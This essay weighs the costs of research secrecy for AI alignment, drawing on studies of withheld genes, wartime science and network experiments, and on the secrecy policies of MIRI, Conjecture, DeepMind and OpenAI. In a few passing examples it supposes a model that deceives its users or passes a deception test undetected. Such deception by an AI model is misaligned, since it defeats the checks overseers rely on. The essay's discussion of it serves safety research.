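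Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu studied the US rule requiring the patent office to publish most applications after 18 months. Previously, it published nothing until it granted the patent. Gross lists their study among several on faster or wider access to patents, which between them find more local patenting, citations and licensing. Some legal scholars doubt that inventors learn much from patents. They argue that lawyers draft patents to reveal as little as possible and that much of the technical content is available elsewhere. If they are right, the effect of publishing patents sooner is weak evidence about the effect of hiding a finding. The wartime orders are a better guide to secrecy because they barred inventors from disclosing their work by any route.

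Openness can also mean permission to use knowledge that is already public. After the First World War, the United States let its firms use German patents under compulsory licences, and American inventors patented more in the 1930s as a result, according to a study by Moser and Voena that Iaria and colleagues cite.

Walsh, Cho and Cohen surveyed academic biomedical researchers, and the answers suggest that people who cannot get data, software or materials tend to choose different projects. This supports Williams's worry that some of the research missing from Celera's genes had moved to other genes. Surveys help explain how restrictions change what scientists do, because scientists know why they dropped a project, which citation counts cannot show. But surveys cannot measure how much discovery was lost. Scientists can only guess what a dropped project would have found, and they cannot report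 the loss of a finding they never heard of. They may also be less willing to report refusing a request than having one refused.

### How much was lost, and for how long

| What changed | Comparison | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celera restricted use of its genes (Williams) | Genes made public in the same year | 20–30% less follow-on research and product development | Some research may have moved to other genes |
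| War and boycott divided science (Iaria and colleagues) | American biochemists against American biologists | 33% fewer papers by the biochemists | The war disrupted much besides reading |
| The US patent office ordered inventions into secrecy (Gross) | Firms' secret patents filed in 1945 against those filed in 1940 | The later ones were nearly 15% more likely to be cited | The orders also blocked patent rights and sales |
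| Restrictions on engineered mice ended (Murray and colleagues) | Papers on unaffected mice | 20–40% more citations | Citing a paper is not the same as using the mouse |

Averaging these percentages would be a mistake because they measure different things. Three rows measure how much people used a restricted finding. The row on the war measures how much less scientists produced when they could not read other people's findings, which is closer to the situation of an alignment researcher outside the companies. The two can differ a lot. If a scientist might draw on a hundred findings, restricting one may end all work on that finding but barely reduce her output.

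The effects in the table are all changes in the volume of research, but its variety can change separately. A field might write 100 papers spread evenly across ten approaches, only one of which will work. If secrecy removes a quarter of the papers at random, the field very probably still tries all ten approaches. If secrecy instead drives everyone into seven of them, the field still produces 100 papers but has a 30% chance of missing the approach that works. A count of papers would show a serious loss in the first case, which is harmless, and no loss in the second.

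The limited evidence on variety is mixed. According to Williams, Murray and colleagues found that restrictions on the mice reduced the diversity of experiments. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles and found that the war made research in the two camps less alike, by about half a standard deviation, and that the two had not fully converged again by the late 1920s. So the division probably made science as a whole more varied, even though the scientists it cut off introduced fewer new concepts.

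The studies also differ on how long the damage lasts, though less than they first appear to. Williams and Gross both find that interest in a finding recovers within a few years of its release. But knowledge about genes released a year late stayed about a year behind, even as it kept growing. By 1927, journals were reaching Harvard almost as promptly as before the war, yet in 1930 the scientists who had depended on enemy research had still not regained their relative position. They had perhaps lost contacts and students as well as access to journals, and a longer break may be harder to repair.

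For most purposes, a permanent lag of a year does only modest harm. Patients, for example, get a diagnostic test in 2008 instead of 2007. In alignment, the same lag could shorten the safety margin by a year.

### Would alignment research lose as much?

AI research does not yet seem to have a natural experiment of this kind. Researchers would need to know which findings a company had withheld, and the company would need to have released them at dates unrelated to their importance. DeepMind's reported six-month embargo meets neither condition. Outsiders do not know which papers it covered, and it applied to papers that the company considered strategically sensitive. The case for expecting a similar loss in alignment research therefore depends on how similar it is to the other sciences.

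Alignment may be less vulnerable to secrecy because the field is small. Researchers know one another, so they can hear about a result in conversation, where geneticists would have had to wait for a paper. There are also fewer outsiders who could use any given finding. But averages are a poor guide in a small field. The average human gene had 2.2 publications between 2001 and 2009, but the median gene had none, and one had 231. If alignment findings are similarly uneven, a few secrets account for nearly all the slowdown in research. The war's effect was also uneven, falling mainly on the strongest scientists and on access to the very best work. Cutting off one exceptional alignment researcher from one exceptional result could matter more than many other restrictions combined.

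Being mostly digital helps alignment research less than one might expect. An alignment paper can reach everyone in seconds, whereas Harvard had to wait for ships. But Celera's data was also digital, and the company gave it away on DVD, yet follow-on research still fell because of the contract. Much alignment work also needs more than a paper. A researcher who reads that a company's model sometimes deceives its users may need that model to investigate why, much as a geneticist needed the mouse. Once an owner decides to share digital material, though, copying it costs almost nothing.

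Fast reinvention limits the loss more reliably. If another group will find and publish the same result in six months, withholding it for two years delays outsiders' follow-on work by only six months, though the second group has to repeat the work. Reinvention doesn't help outsiders if the second group is another company with the same motives for secrecy. Even when the second group does publish, the delay can matter. In the Celera case, everybody knew that the public project would reproduce everything Celera had within two years, yet follow-on work on the genes that waited longest still fell behind.

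The loss also depends on the type of secrecy. Celera's genes were public knowledge with conditions attached, so they are a reasonable model for a company that lets outsiders study its system on restrictive terms. A loss of 20–30% of follow-on work is a sensible first guess there, but it is far too low for a nondisclosed-by-default result that nobody outside has heard of. Outsiders can't follow up on such a result until it leaks or somebody rediscovers it, so the loss depends almost entirely on how long that takes and how much the discoverers can do with it alone.

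Even a large loss of follow-on work per finding may delay the field only slightly. Suppose that solving some alignment problem would take three years of follow-on work at the normal pace. If restrictions cut the pace of all that work by 25%, it would take four years. If restrictions applied to only a fifth of the findings the work draws on, and each finding contributed equally, the overall pace would fall by 5% and the delay would be about two months. The delay would be shorter if researchers shifted effort from restricted findings to open ones. It would be much longer if the restricted fifth included a result that everything else depended on, and companies are more likely to withhold their best work than their worst.

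None of these studies estimates the harm from openness. More research on a human gene is nearly always welcome, so Williams can reasonably treat every missing paper as a loss. Gross comes closest. He shows that the wartime orders probably kept technology out of public view, but he does not estimate how much that helped the war effort. In alignment, a count of later papers would include some capabilities research, which should be counted as a harm. The natural experiments are good evidence that closing off findings slows the research that depends on them, but whether alignment would gain from opening findings depends on which research that would speed up.

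## Can sharing less lead to better research?

Withholding findings slows the research that depends on them, but it might also lead to better answers, because constant communication might make researchers agree too early. Suppose several alignment groups are each developing a different way to detect deception in a model. One gets a fairly good result and announces it at once. The others switch to its method, and nobody finishes work on an approach that would have done better. If the first group had waited six months, somebody might have finished the better one.

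Researchers have tested the idea in simulations, in puzzle-solving experiments with volunteers, and in a programming contest. Most of these studies compare groups whose members see everyone's results with groups whose members see only a few neighbours' results. Few of the tests involve anyone keeping a result secret permanently.

### When bad luck misleads everyone

The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In Zollman (2007), *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, he simulated a community of scientists choosing between two options. Doctors choosing between two drugs are a convenient example. Drug A works half the time, and everyone knows it. Drug B is new and works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is the better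 drug. They then repeat four steps:

1. Each doctor chooses B if her belief is above 0.5, and A if it is below.
2. She gives the drug to 1,000 patients and counts the successes.
3. She looks at her own results and those of her neighbours in the network.
4. She revises her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

The simulation stops when every doctor has chosen A or every doctor is almost certain that B is better. Patients who take A reveal nothing about B, so once all the doctors have chosen A, they never discover their mistake.

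If B works for *k* patients out of *n*, a doctor multiplies her odds that B is better by (0.501/0.499)^(2*k* − *n*). Suppose her belief that B is better starts at 0.52, and B works for 480 patients out of 1,000. She multiplies her odds by 0.85, so her belief falls to 0.48 and she goes back to A. About one batch in ten is at least this bad, even though B is the better drug.

Zollman tried groups of three to ten in several arrangements, including a ring, where each doctor sees two neighbours, and a complete network, where everyone sees everyone. He also tried every possible network of six. Groups with more connections settled on an answer sooner but were more often wrong.

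The extra data that doctors share in a complete network barely helps, because the two drugs are so similar. A single batch of 1,000 patients makes B, the better drug, look worse 46% of the time. Ten pooled batches still do so 42% of the time, and in a complete network they then mislead all ten doctors. In a ring, each batch reaches only three doctors, so at least one doctor is more likely to keep using B, and her neighbours can later learn from her results.

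*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model under a much wider range of conditions, with at least 10,000 simulations for each. It found that the ring's advantage soon disappears as B improves. The table below shows the results for ten doctors with 1,000 patients each. The middle column is a separate calculation that helps explain the results.

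| How often B works | Batches that point the wrong way | Advantage of the ring in reaching the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | Largest |
| 51% | 25% | Less than 2 percentage points |
| 52.5% | 5% | None |

The advantage also shrinks as the group grows, while the delay gets much longer. With 100 doctors and B working 50.1% of the time, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of simulations, after an average of 20 rounds. The ring always reached the right answer but took 1,977 rounds, almost a hundred times as long.

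Sparse networks therefore help only when there are few researchers, each collects little data, and the options are hard to tell apart. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than keeping data from people. A community can demand more evidence before abandoning an option, or include some stubborn members who keep working on the unpopular one. In a 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version, they conclude only that their results should somewhat reduce confidence that the effect matters in real communities.

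Changing the researchers' behaviour can reverse the result. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents sometimes try the option they think is worse. If they do this often enough, complete networks do better than rings, though this effect also disappears when the better option is easy to recognise. Holman and Bruner added biased agents who only want to win the others over, and again the more connected communities did better. This is relevant to alignment because a company may want others to believe that its safety methods work.

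Alignment probably comes closer to Zollman's conditions than most sciences do. It has few groups, and their experiments may barely distinguish a method that makes a model honest from one that doesn't. Hiding results from one another protects groups against unlucky data, but not against a shared mistake in how they measure success. Zollman's doctors can at least count cures correctly, whereas if every alignment group relies on a test that a deceptive model can pass, they will all get the same misleading result.

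### When a good answer crowds out a better one

A group can converge too early even when all its data is accurate. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated agents working on a complex problem, in which the value of changing one part of a solution depends on the other parts. Such problems have many local peaks, which are solutions that any small change would make worse, even though a very different solution would be much better.

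In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, less successful agents copy more successful ones, and agents also look for improvements of their own. If news travels fast, they soon all hold versions of the same decent solution and search the same small area around it. Agents in slow networks do worse at first, but they explore more widely and end up with better solutions. Demanding more evidence before copying would not help agents in fast networks, because the solution they copy is the best found so far.

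Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested this with 180 data scientists in eight pairs of competing groups. Seven pairs had ten people in each group, and the last had twenty. Everyone had to choose which variables to include in a statistical model. One problem was to predict a large company's weekly sales from 14 possible variables, which allows 16,384 different models. In each of 15 rounds, participants could add or remove one variable or copy somebody else's whole model. In one group of each pair, they saw the four best models in the entire group. In the other, they saw the models of four fixed neighbours, so people in both groups had the same amount to read.

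After the first round, the average model in the well-connected groups was 69% better than in the poorly connected ones, because 64% of participants had immediately copied the best one available. By the end, the poorly connected group had won in all eight pairs. Its best model was 20% better on average, and in four pairs it found the best possible model, which no well-connected group did. People in both kinds of group chose to explore equally often, but those in the poorly connected groups started from more varied places, so they discovered 36% more distinct models.

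The rules of the competition made this outcome more likely. Whenever a change made someone's model worse, the software restored the previous version, so nobody could accept a temporary setback to reach something better. Brackbill and Centola chose these rules to represent fields where people face pressure to improve at every step. In simulations, the pattern held even when people could sometimes make random moves. An alignment researcher, by contrast, can spend a year on a method that currently does worse than the standard one, if her employer allows it.

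Mason and Watts had earlier reached the opposite result in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), which reported 256 online experiments with groups of 16. Players had 15 rounds to search a desert map for hidden oil fields, and they could see where their neighbours in the network had drilled and how much oil those neighbours had found. Groups in which information travelled quickly did better, even though Mason and Watts had designed the map to reward exploration, which should have favoured slow networks. Real players' decisions to copy or explore depended partly on the network they were in, whereas agents in the earlier simulations had followed the same rule for when to copy in every network.

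The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because "well connected" meant something different in each. In the oil game, every player had three neighbours, and only the pattern of connections varied. With 16 players, the average distance between two people is then at least 2.2 steps. In Brackbill and Centola's poorly connected groups of ten, it was about 1.7. By this measure, even the fastest network in the oil game was slower than most of the "slow" networks in the other experiment. Perhaps groups do best somewhere between the extremes, though the tasks also differed in ways that could explain the results.

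Studies of real teams give some support to the idea that a moderate amount of contact works best. *Patterns of ties in problem-solving networks and their dynamic properties* cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies of teams of 3 to 15 people, in which teams with more ties between members did modestly better. Other studies found that performance rose and then fell as ties became denser, and some found no relationship. Studies like these cannot easily show whether more contact improves performance or results from it, since people may talk more to colleagues when a project is going well.

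### Copying an answer or combining several

The harm from early sharing also depends on how people use the information. *What Makes Groups Successful?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes simulations suggesting that slow networks are better when people copy whoever has the best solution, because the whole group can then settle on one early success. If people instead adopt the solution that most others propose, fast networks are better. A single lucky result is then less likely to spread, since several people have to choose it first.

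People can also use one another's knowledge without copying. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models agents with different skills who can work together to find solutions that neither would have found alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same number of agents working independently. Sparse networks led to better results when agents mostly copied, while dense networks were better when they mostly collaborated. An alignment team that reads about another company's training method may simply adopt it. If the two teams worked on the method together, they might find a flaw that neither would have noticed alone.

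People can only combine ideas if they have different ones. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) compared fully and partly connected groups of the same size in a game where players built complex innovations out of simpler ones. In the fully connected groups, players copied the most successful person, and most of the variety in their ideas disappeared. The partly connected groups kept pursuing several approaches and produced complex solutions that no fully connected group reached. They still needed some contact between players to combine their discoveries.

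Contact can also affect the facts people gather differently from the theories they propose. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) had people solve a complex problem in networks of 16 that varied in how tightly members were clustered. In tightly clustered networks, people gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories. Perhaps alignment groups should therefore share experimental data early and wait before sharing their interpretations. That extrapolates from one laboratory task, and a group worried about capabilities may consider the data more dangerous to share than the interpretations.

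How much sharing helps also depends on the stage of the work. In *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization* (2023), teams whose members interacted more were modestly better at refining their work and modestly worse at innovating. Alignment researchers do both kinds of work. Someone making a known test for deception cheaper to run has little to lose from seeing every other version of it, but someone looking for an entirely new kind of test might benefit from less exposure to the existing ones.

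### Sharing at intervals

Another way to preserve variety is to let everyone see everything, but less often. Lazer and Friedman's simulation suggested that timing matters, because faster communication had the same effect as a better-connected network. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) tested this directly in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*. They asked people in groups of three to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map. Some saw their partners' routes after every round, some after every third round, and some never.

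Groups whose members never saw one another's routes often found the best possible route, but their average route was poor. Groups in constant contact had a better average but found the best route less often. Groups with contact every third round found the best route about as often as the isolated groups did, and their average was close to that of groups in constant contact. Their biggest improvements came in rounds when they saw other people's routes after a period apart.

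Bernstein and colleagues also found that letting people save their best route and reload it later raised the average result but reduced exploration, much as constant contact did. People can therefore get stuck on their own early success without outside influence, so isolating a research group does not guarantee that it will keep trying new ideas.

Boudreau and Lakhani ran a larger test in a setting closer to real research. In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2015), they divided 733 participants in a programming contest into separate groups working on the same computational biology problem. In some groups, participants could see and reuse one another's solutions during the contest, while in others, solutions stayed secret until the end.

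Openness during the contest led fewer people to take part and made those who did work less. They still performed better on average, because they concentrated on the approaches that were already doing best. Under secrecy, people tried a wider range of approaches, and their results varied more. The better policy depends partly on whether the sponsor needs many good solutions or expects a breakthrough from an unusual approach.

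In alignment, the fall in effort is probably a bigger problem for companies, which lose an advantage when rivals reuse their work, than for nonprofits that want the problem solved. Secrecy in the contest also ended on a fixed date, after which everyone could learn from all the work.

### Experiments with AI research agents

Researchers can run the same AI agents twice and change only what the agents can read. *AgentRxiv* included a limited test of this kind. When its single automated laboratory could not read its own earlier papers, its accuracy stalled between 73% and 74%, four to five points lower than when it could. This measures the value of a laboratory's access to its own earlier papers more than the value of sharing between groups. *AgentRxiv* also tested three laboratories in parallel, but they all shared their papers, so comparing them with the single laboratory cannot separate the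 effect of sharing from the effect of having more laboratories.

Anthropic (2026) ran parallel copies of Claude as automated alignment researchers, working on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The copies could all post findings to a shared forum and read each other's posts. They made more progress when Anthropic gave each a different starting direction, even a vague one. Without assigned directions, they quickly settled on similar ideas. Since the copies had the forum in both cases, this comparison does not show how they would have done without it.

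Cutting off communication among copies of one AI model may add little variety to their research, since they may choose the same approach independently. Giving them different assignments is a more dependable source of variety. The same is probably true of human researchers who trained together and read the same papers.

### A pause is different from permanent secrecy

Almost all the experiments that favour less sharing still let good solutions spread eventually. In Brackbill and Centola's poorly connected groups, a discovery could reach everyone by passing from neighbour to neighbour. By the final round of one trial, nearly every member had the best model. In the intermittent groups, people saw their partners' routes every third round. The groups benefited because people first explored separately and then learned from one another.

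Suppose ten groups work separately for a year on different approaches, each with an independent 20% chance of working. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If the groups then share their results, all ten can use whatever worked, whereas without sharing only two groups on average would have a working method. Now suppose the groups share constantly from the start, and early enthusiasm draws them all into the same two approaches. The chance that at least one works is then only 1 − 0.8^2, or 36%. In this example, sharing after a year is better than sharing constantly or never sharing. With less crowding, constant sharing would look better, because groups could use each success as soon as it appeared.

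Alignment groups could also keep their approaches varied without hiding everything, by publishing their plans and failures immediately and holding back promising results for a few months. Sharing plans and failures helps groups try different approaches, whereas news of an early success draws everyone to the same one. Companies usually do nearly the reverse, announcing successful products and keeping plans and failed experiments to themselves.

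The best length for a pause is unknown, because rounds in a puzzle do not correspond to months of research. A pause has to be long enough for groups to develop their own ideas, but others cannot use the results until it ends. In the trial that Brackbill and Centola describe in most detail, most members of the poorly connected group had overtaken the other group's best model by round 5 of 15. If the competition had ended after round 2, the well-connected group would have been ahead. Similarly, if powerful AI is only a year or two away, alignment researchers may do better to adopt the best available method quickly than to keep searching for a better one.

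DeepMind's reported six-month embargo could be a useful pause if the papers come out afterwards. A nondisclosed-by-default policy sets no date for outsiders to start learning from the work. MIRI's researchers may well have thought more freely in private, but the rest of the field benefits only if some of the results eventually reach it.

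## What has secrecy cost alignment groups and AI companies so far?

MIRI tried working in private on a large scale. It began new research directions in 2017, announced its nondisclosed-by-default policy in November 2018, and said in December 2020 that its main secret project had "largely failed". Conjecture, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since adopted their own secrecy rules. Outsiders know about the drawbacks of this secrecy mainly from published policies and from staff who spoke to journalists.

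### What MIRI expected

MIRI (2018) wanted new foundations for optimisation, the process of searching for better solutions. Most modern AI relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network to reduce its errors. The resulting systems are hard to understand, and MIRI hoped to find an alternative whose workings would be clear from the start. Its staff called their aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

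The most distinctive argument for secrecy was that researchers should not have "walls within their own heads". People who intend to publish everything can look only for ideas that are clearly safe to share. Soares, then MIRI's director, thought this ruled out a huge range of ideas that were only probably safe, which might well include the deepest insights. Under the new policy, researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues without first settling fears about its dangers, many of which would turn out to be silly. They could assess the dangers later, if somebody wanted to release the idea.

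Soares also expected deconfusion to proceed in sequence, because some insights have to mature before anyone can reach the next. In his reading of history, such insights often came from small communities and spread quickly once they were clear. Having several groups attempt each step could still have helped a lot, because the search for new foundations is very unpredictable. Extra groups would add little if each step took a predictable time.

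MIRI listed five drawbacks it expected from secrecy. Attracting and assessing new researchers would be harder because MIRI would have fewer chances to try working with them. Outside researchers would lose the benefit of its ideas. MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere, and donors would struggle to tell whether its work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also take effort and cause social friction. MIRI planned to offset some of the recruitment problem and was not very worried about outsiders' loss, since few of them used its theories. It expected to bear the other three drawbacks in full.

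Even so, MIRI predicted "a significant net speed-up to our research progress". The prediction could be right even if secrecy had large drawbacks. Suppose researchers working in public avoid 30% of the promising directions, while those working in secret explore them all but move 20% more slowly because they get less feedback. The secret group then works at 80% of the ideal pace and the public group at 70%.

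However, the prediction covered only MIRI's own progress. If its secrecy also slowed each of ten similar outside groups by two percentage points, the outsiders would lose 20 points in total and MIRI would gain 10. MIRI argued that outsiders would lose far less, though Soares accepted that losing collaboration with the few who shared its interests was a real drawback. He also recognised that the longer MIRI waited to release a finding, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to have already repeated the work.

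### Why the failure proves so little

In December 2019, MIRI thought it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the project had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Progress had also been too slow given the deadline he believed the field faced.

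Secrecy was not among his three possible causes, but it could still have contributed. An outside reviewer might have caught a flaw in the theory or a badly chosen experiment, and people in a closed group can't easily know what a reviewer would have told them. On the other hand, privacy may have let MIRI attempt something it would never have tried in public and made it easier to give up. No comparable group tried the same ideas in the open, and outsiders could not inspect the work to find out where it went wrong, so the failure does not show whether secrecy helped or hurt.

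Most projects this ambitious fail anyway, so one more failure says little about how MIRI ran it. Suppose such a project has a 10% chance of success in the open, and the question is whether secrecy cuts this to 5% or makes no difference. If secrecy does cut it, a secret project fails 95% of the time. If not, it fails 90% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing one secret project fail, put the probability that secrecy does harm at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. To detect a difference of this size reliably, a researcher would need more than 400 secret projects and as many open ones. (This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.)

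MIRI published some of its research during the same period, including Cartesian frames, a way of describing how an agent relates to its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis one has considered may be wrong. But MIRI chose what to publish and warned that its public work was unrepresentative, so this work is not a fair comparison for its secret research. Officials also chose which wartime inventions to keep secret, but Gross could compare early orders with late ones. MIRI's policy didn't vary in a way that allows a similar comparison.

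In March 2020, during the pandemic, much of MIRI moved to more rural areas, where many researchers lived and worked together in small groups. They found that research seemed to move faster, with quicker feedback, more experiments on the points that mattered most, and more changes of direction. The biggest change was moving away from the secret project, so MIRI may have given it up when it did partly because its staff were working better.

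Secrecy clearly did harm in one way, by limiting what other researchers can learn from the failure. Anyone who now wants to replace gradient descent knows that a capable group spent several years on the problem and lost hope. They do not know which versions MIRI tried or which of Soares's three explanations is correct, so they cannot tell whether to avoid the whole idea or only MIRI's approach. A full account might still be hazardous, particularly because Soares and others at MIRI retained some hope in the theory, but methods that failed are less likely to help capabilities research than methods that worked.

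### Paying for research that donors cannot see

MIRI's policy immediately made it hard for donors to judge its work. One reviewer, who compared AI safety charities each year for prospective donors, found in late 2018 that MIRI had published almost nothing that year. The reviewer did not want MIRI to reveal dangerous ideas for the sake of money. But donors cannot tell from outside whether a group that publishes nothing has made important discoveries, has failed to make any, or simply enjoys believing that it has exciting secrets. The reviewer also worried that if the best work stayed hidden, alignment would look unproductive to people thinking of joining the field.

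One possible remedy was for major donors to read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones. Small donors would have to trust the large donors' judgement as well as MIRI's, but large donors have enough at stake to justify inspecting the work carefully.

A researcher whom MIRI funded argued instead that donors can judge an organisation by its public output even if some of its work is secret. If a group spends half its budget on secret work, and the other half still produces more than rival groups do with their whole budgets, a donor can support it without knowing what the secret half achieved. This works for a group with a strong public programme. But it gives no credit for secret research, so a group that moves its best people into secret work will look worse to donors even if it is doing better.

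MIRI does not seem to have run short of money. In 2020 it reported $4.38 million from the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, about two-thirds of the total, along with $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, and held no formal fundraiser in the winter because its plans were unsettled and it already had strong support. Secrecy may be easier to sustain with one large backer than with thousands of small ones, though MIRI might have had much the same donors without secrecy.

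The problem came up again at the end of 2025, when MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years. By then MIRI had largely moved from technical research to warning the public and policymakers about superintelligence. One prospective donor asked for a list of past projects and their costs. The donor suggested that MIRI could still give the hours spent, the general type of work and whether it was continuing for projects too dangerous to describe.

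A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that people somewhat overestimate how much MIRI withholds for fear of speeding up AI. The employee said the main other reason for not publishing complete lists was that MIRI wanted to be free to try many unlikely ideas without justifying each one. The employee still thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, but said it had produced essentially nothing. Secrecy therefore explains only part of donors' difficulty. The donor's suggestion would recover some of the lost accountability at little risk, unless an organisation shares Conjecture's view that even the number of secret projects should be hidden.

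MIRI also made exceptions for its own staff. One researcher agreed with MIRI before joining that his work would be public by default, because he believed making AI safe would take a whole field. A defender of the policy thought researchers should publish without any bureaucracy if everyone on the project considered it obviously safe. The policy was meant to relieve researchers of pressure to decide too soon.

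Even a few secrets may make it harder for people to talk about everything else. One commentator on the policy advised a friend seeking alignment jobs not to accept secrets lightly. Someone who accepts the wrong secret may be unable to give the real reasons for their beliefs, and may stop talking to outsiders because checking every sentence is so tiring. If that happens often, the number of secret projects at an organisation understates how much its secrecy harms the field.

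### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture published its internal policy in 2022, partly so that other groups could hold the company to account and improve on the policy. Each secret project has a list of the people who know about it, and the policy also requires a written record of any facts they may share more widely. One senior leader acts as coordinator and can see every secret and private project, with named successors.

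The coordinator partly solves duplicated work because he can see when two sealed teams are unknowingly testing the same idea. He can also speak to his counterpart when Conjecture collaborates with another organisation on something secret. But the company depends heavily on his time and judgement, and he also decides whether a suspected leak was intentional.

Under these rules, it is much easier to make research secret than to release it. Anyone can ask to start a project in secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Making a secret project private requires the agreement of every member and the coordinator. Making it public then requires every member to agree again, along with a strong majority of trusted outside advisers. If each member independently agrees to a release with probability 90%, a team of five will all agree 59% of the time, and a team of ten 35% of the time. One cautious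 member can therefore keep a harmless result secret. This is reasonable if a mistaken release could be catastrophic, but harder to justify if most of the projects turn out to be harmless.

The rules also slow everyday communication. Members of secret and private projects are supposed to share information aloud and avoid writing it down where possible, although Conjecture accepts that writing spreads knowledge and coordinates work better. In one of its examples, an employee at an informal gathering meets someone with an excellent idea closely related to a secret project. The employee may ask about the idea but may not describe their own work, even if the two never get another chance to talk. Conjecture intended this delay, but it estimates in the same document that 99% of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, valuable only because other people hear them.

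Conjecture also worried about the emotional effects of secrecy. Many of its employees were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues and often talked about their projects. It expected people who could not talk about their work to become stressed and isolated, which would make them more likely to leak. The suggested remedies included giving everyone some work that was not secret and letting them tell a trusted friend the outline of a project. Conjecture also thought it should by default avoid employing people who struggled to keep secrets, which would shrink the already small pool of alignment researchers it could hire.

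Formal secrecy rules may save time and trouble compared with unwritten ones. Without formal rules, people who refuse to discuss their work may seem unfriendly, and each new secret needs its own arrangements. Conjecture hoped that groups with similar policies could talk more freely, since each would know what the other was allowed to pass on.

These drawbacks and benefits were all predictions, because Conjecture wrote the policy at the start of a trial. It promised to be lenient about mistakes in the first few months and planned to review the rules every quarter. The policy is good evidence of what a group that wanted secrecy expected to give up for it, but it does not measure how much time anyone lost.

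### Google DeepMind's limits on publishing

Commercial secrecy has produced more complaints, though most come from people journalists did not name. In April 2025, seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that research faced stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy before publication, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They thought the company wanted to protect its lead. According to Nolan, the new process made it especially hard to publish commercially valuable techniques or work that exposed weaknesses in products.

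One DeepMind researcher could no longer imagine the company releasing its paper on the Transformer, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Google researchers published that design for neural networks in 2017, and it became the basis for ChatGPT and most of its rivals. The example shows how much outsiders can do with one paper, but it is a poor argument for openness if the aim is to keep alignment ahead of capabilities, because much of their work went into building more powerful models.

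How much the reported six-month embargo slows research depends on how much DeepMind and outsiders rely on each other's work. Suppose a problem takes three papers from DeepMind, and each of the last two builds on an outside group's response to the one before. DeepMind holds each paper for six months, and the delays add up, so the third comes out 18 months late. If DeepMind needs no outside responses, its researchers can keep working during the embargoes, and the third paper comes out only six months late. An embargo therefore most delays the kind of back-and-forth that lets outsiders correct a company's mistakes.

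Nolan also presents figures suggesting that DeepMind has become less attractive to researchers. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technology workers, estimates that in the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 research and advanced-engineering staff for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In 2022–23, DeepMind accounted for 49% of such hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but three years later its share was only 18.6%.

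Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less appealing. Work by Gans and colleagues on the trade-off between disclosure and pay gives reason to expect some such effect. But the period began almost two years before the Financial Times reported the rules, and much else changed during it. Current and former employees told Nolan about lucrative offers from rivals, the appeal of shares in companies preparing to go public, low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. Some had also joined to do open-ended science and then had to work on products. In the year to August 2026, 39% of those leaving DeepMind went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep much of their research private, so freedom to publish was probably not the main attraction for most of them.

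A researcher's departure does not necessarily hurt alignment research. If an alignment researcher moves from DeepMind to Anthropic, the field has as many researchers as before. Departures hurt the field only if they interrupt useful work, if the researcher does less alignment research in the new job, or if secrecy drives people out of the field.

### OpenAI's "information tenting"

OpenAI also restricted information within the company. In July 2025, the Financial Times described a system called "information tenting", in which employees can work on or discuss a sensitive project only if the company has cleared them for it. McKay reports in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that while OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model in 2024, only cleared staff could talk about it in shared parts of the office. OpenAI also put some of its technology on computers that never connect to the internet.

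McKay dates the first changes to the summer of 2024. The changes accelerated after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model and OpenAI accused it of copying ChatGPT by training on its answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI described the measures as part of a broad investment in security and denied that any specific incident prompted them.

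Some staff reportedly found it hard to work under these restrictions. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the rules made it harder for teams to collaborate and slowed development, and City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes frustrated teams. But all these articles rely on the same Financial Times report and its unnamed sources, so they do not confirm one another, and none estimates the time lost.

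The person who complained also said that things had since improved, and that more people were getting access to what they needed without being told everything else. Suppose a safety tester needs three of a project's 30 secrets. If OpenAI can share just those three, instead of all 30 or none, it removes most of the friction while exposing very little.

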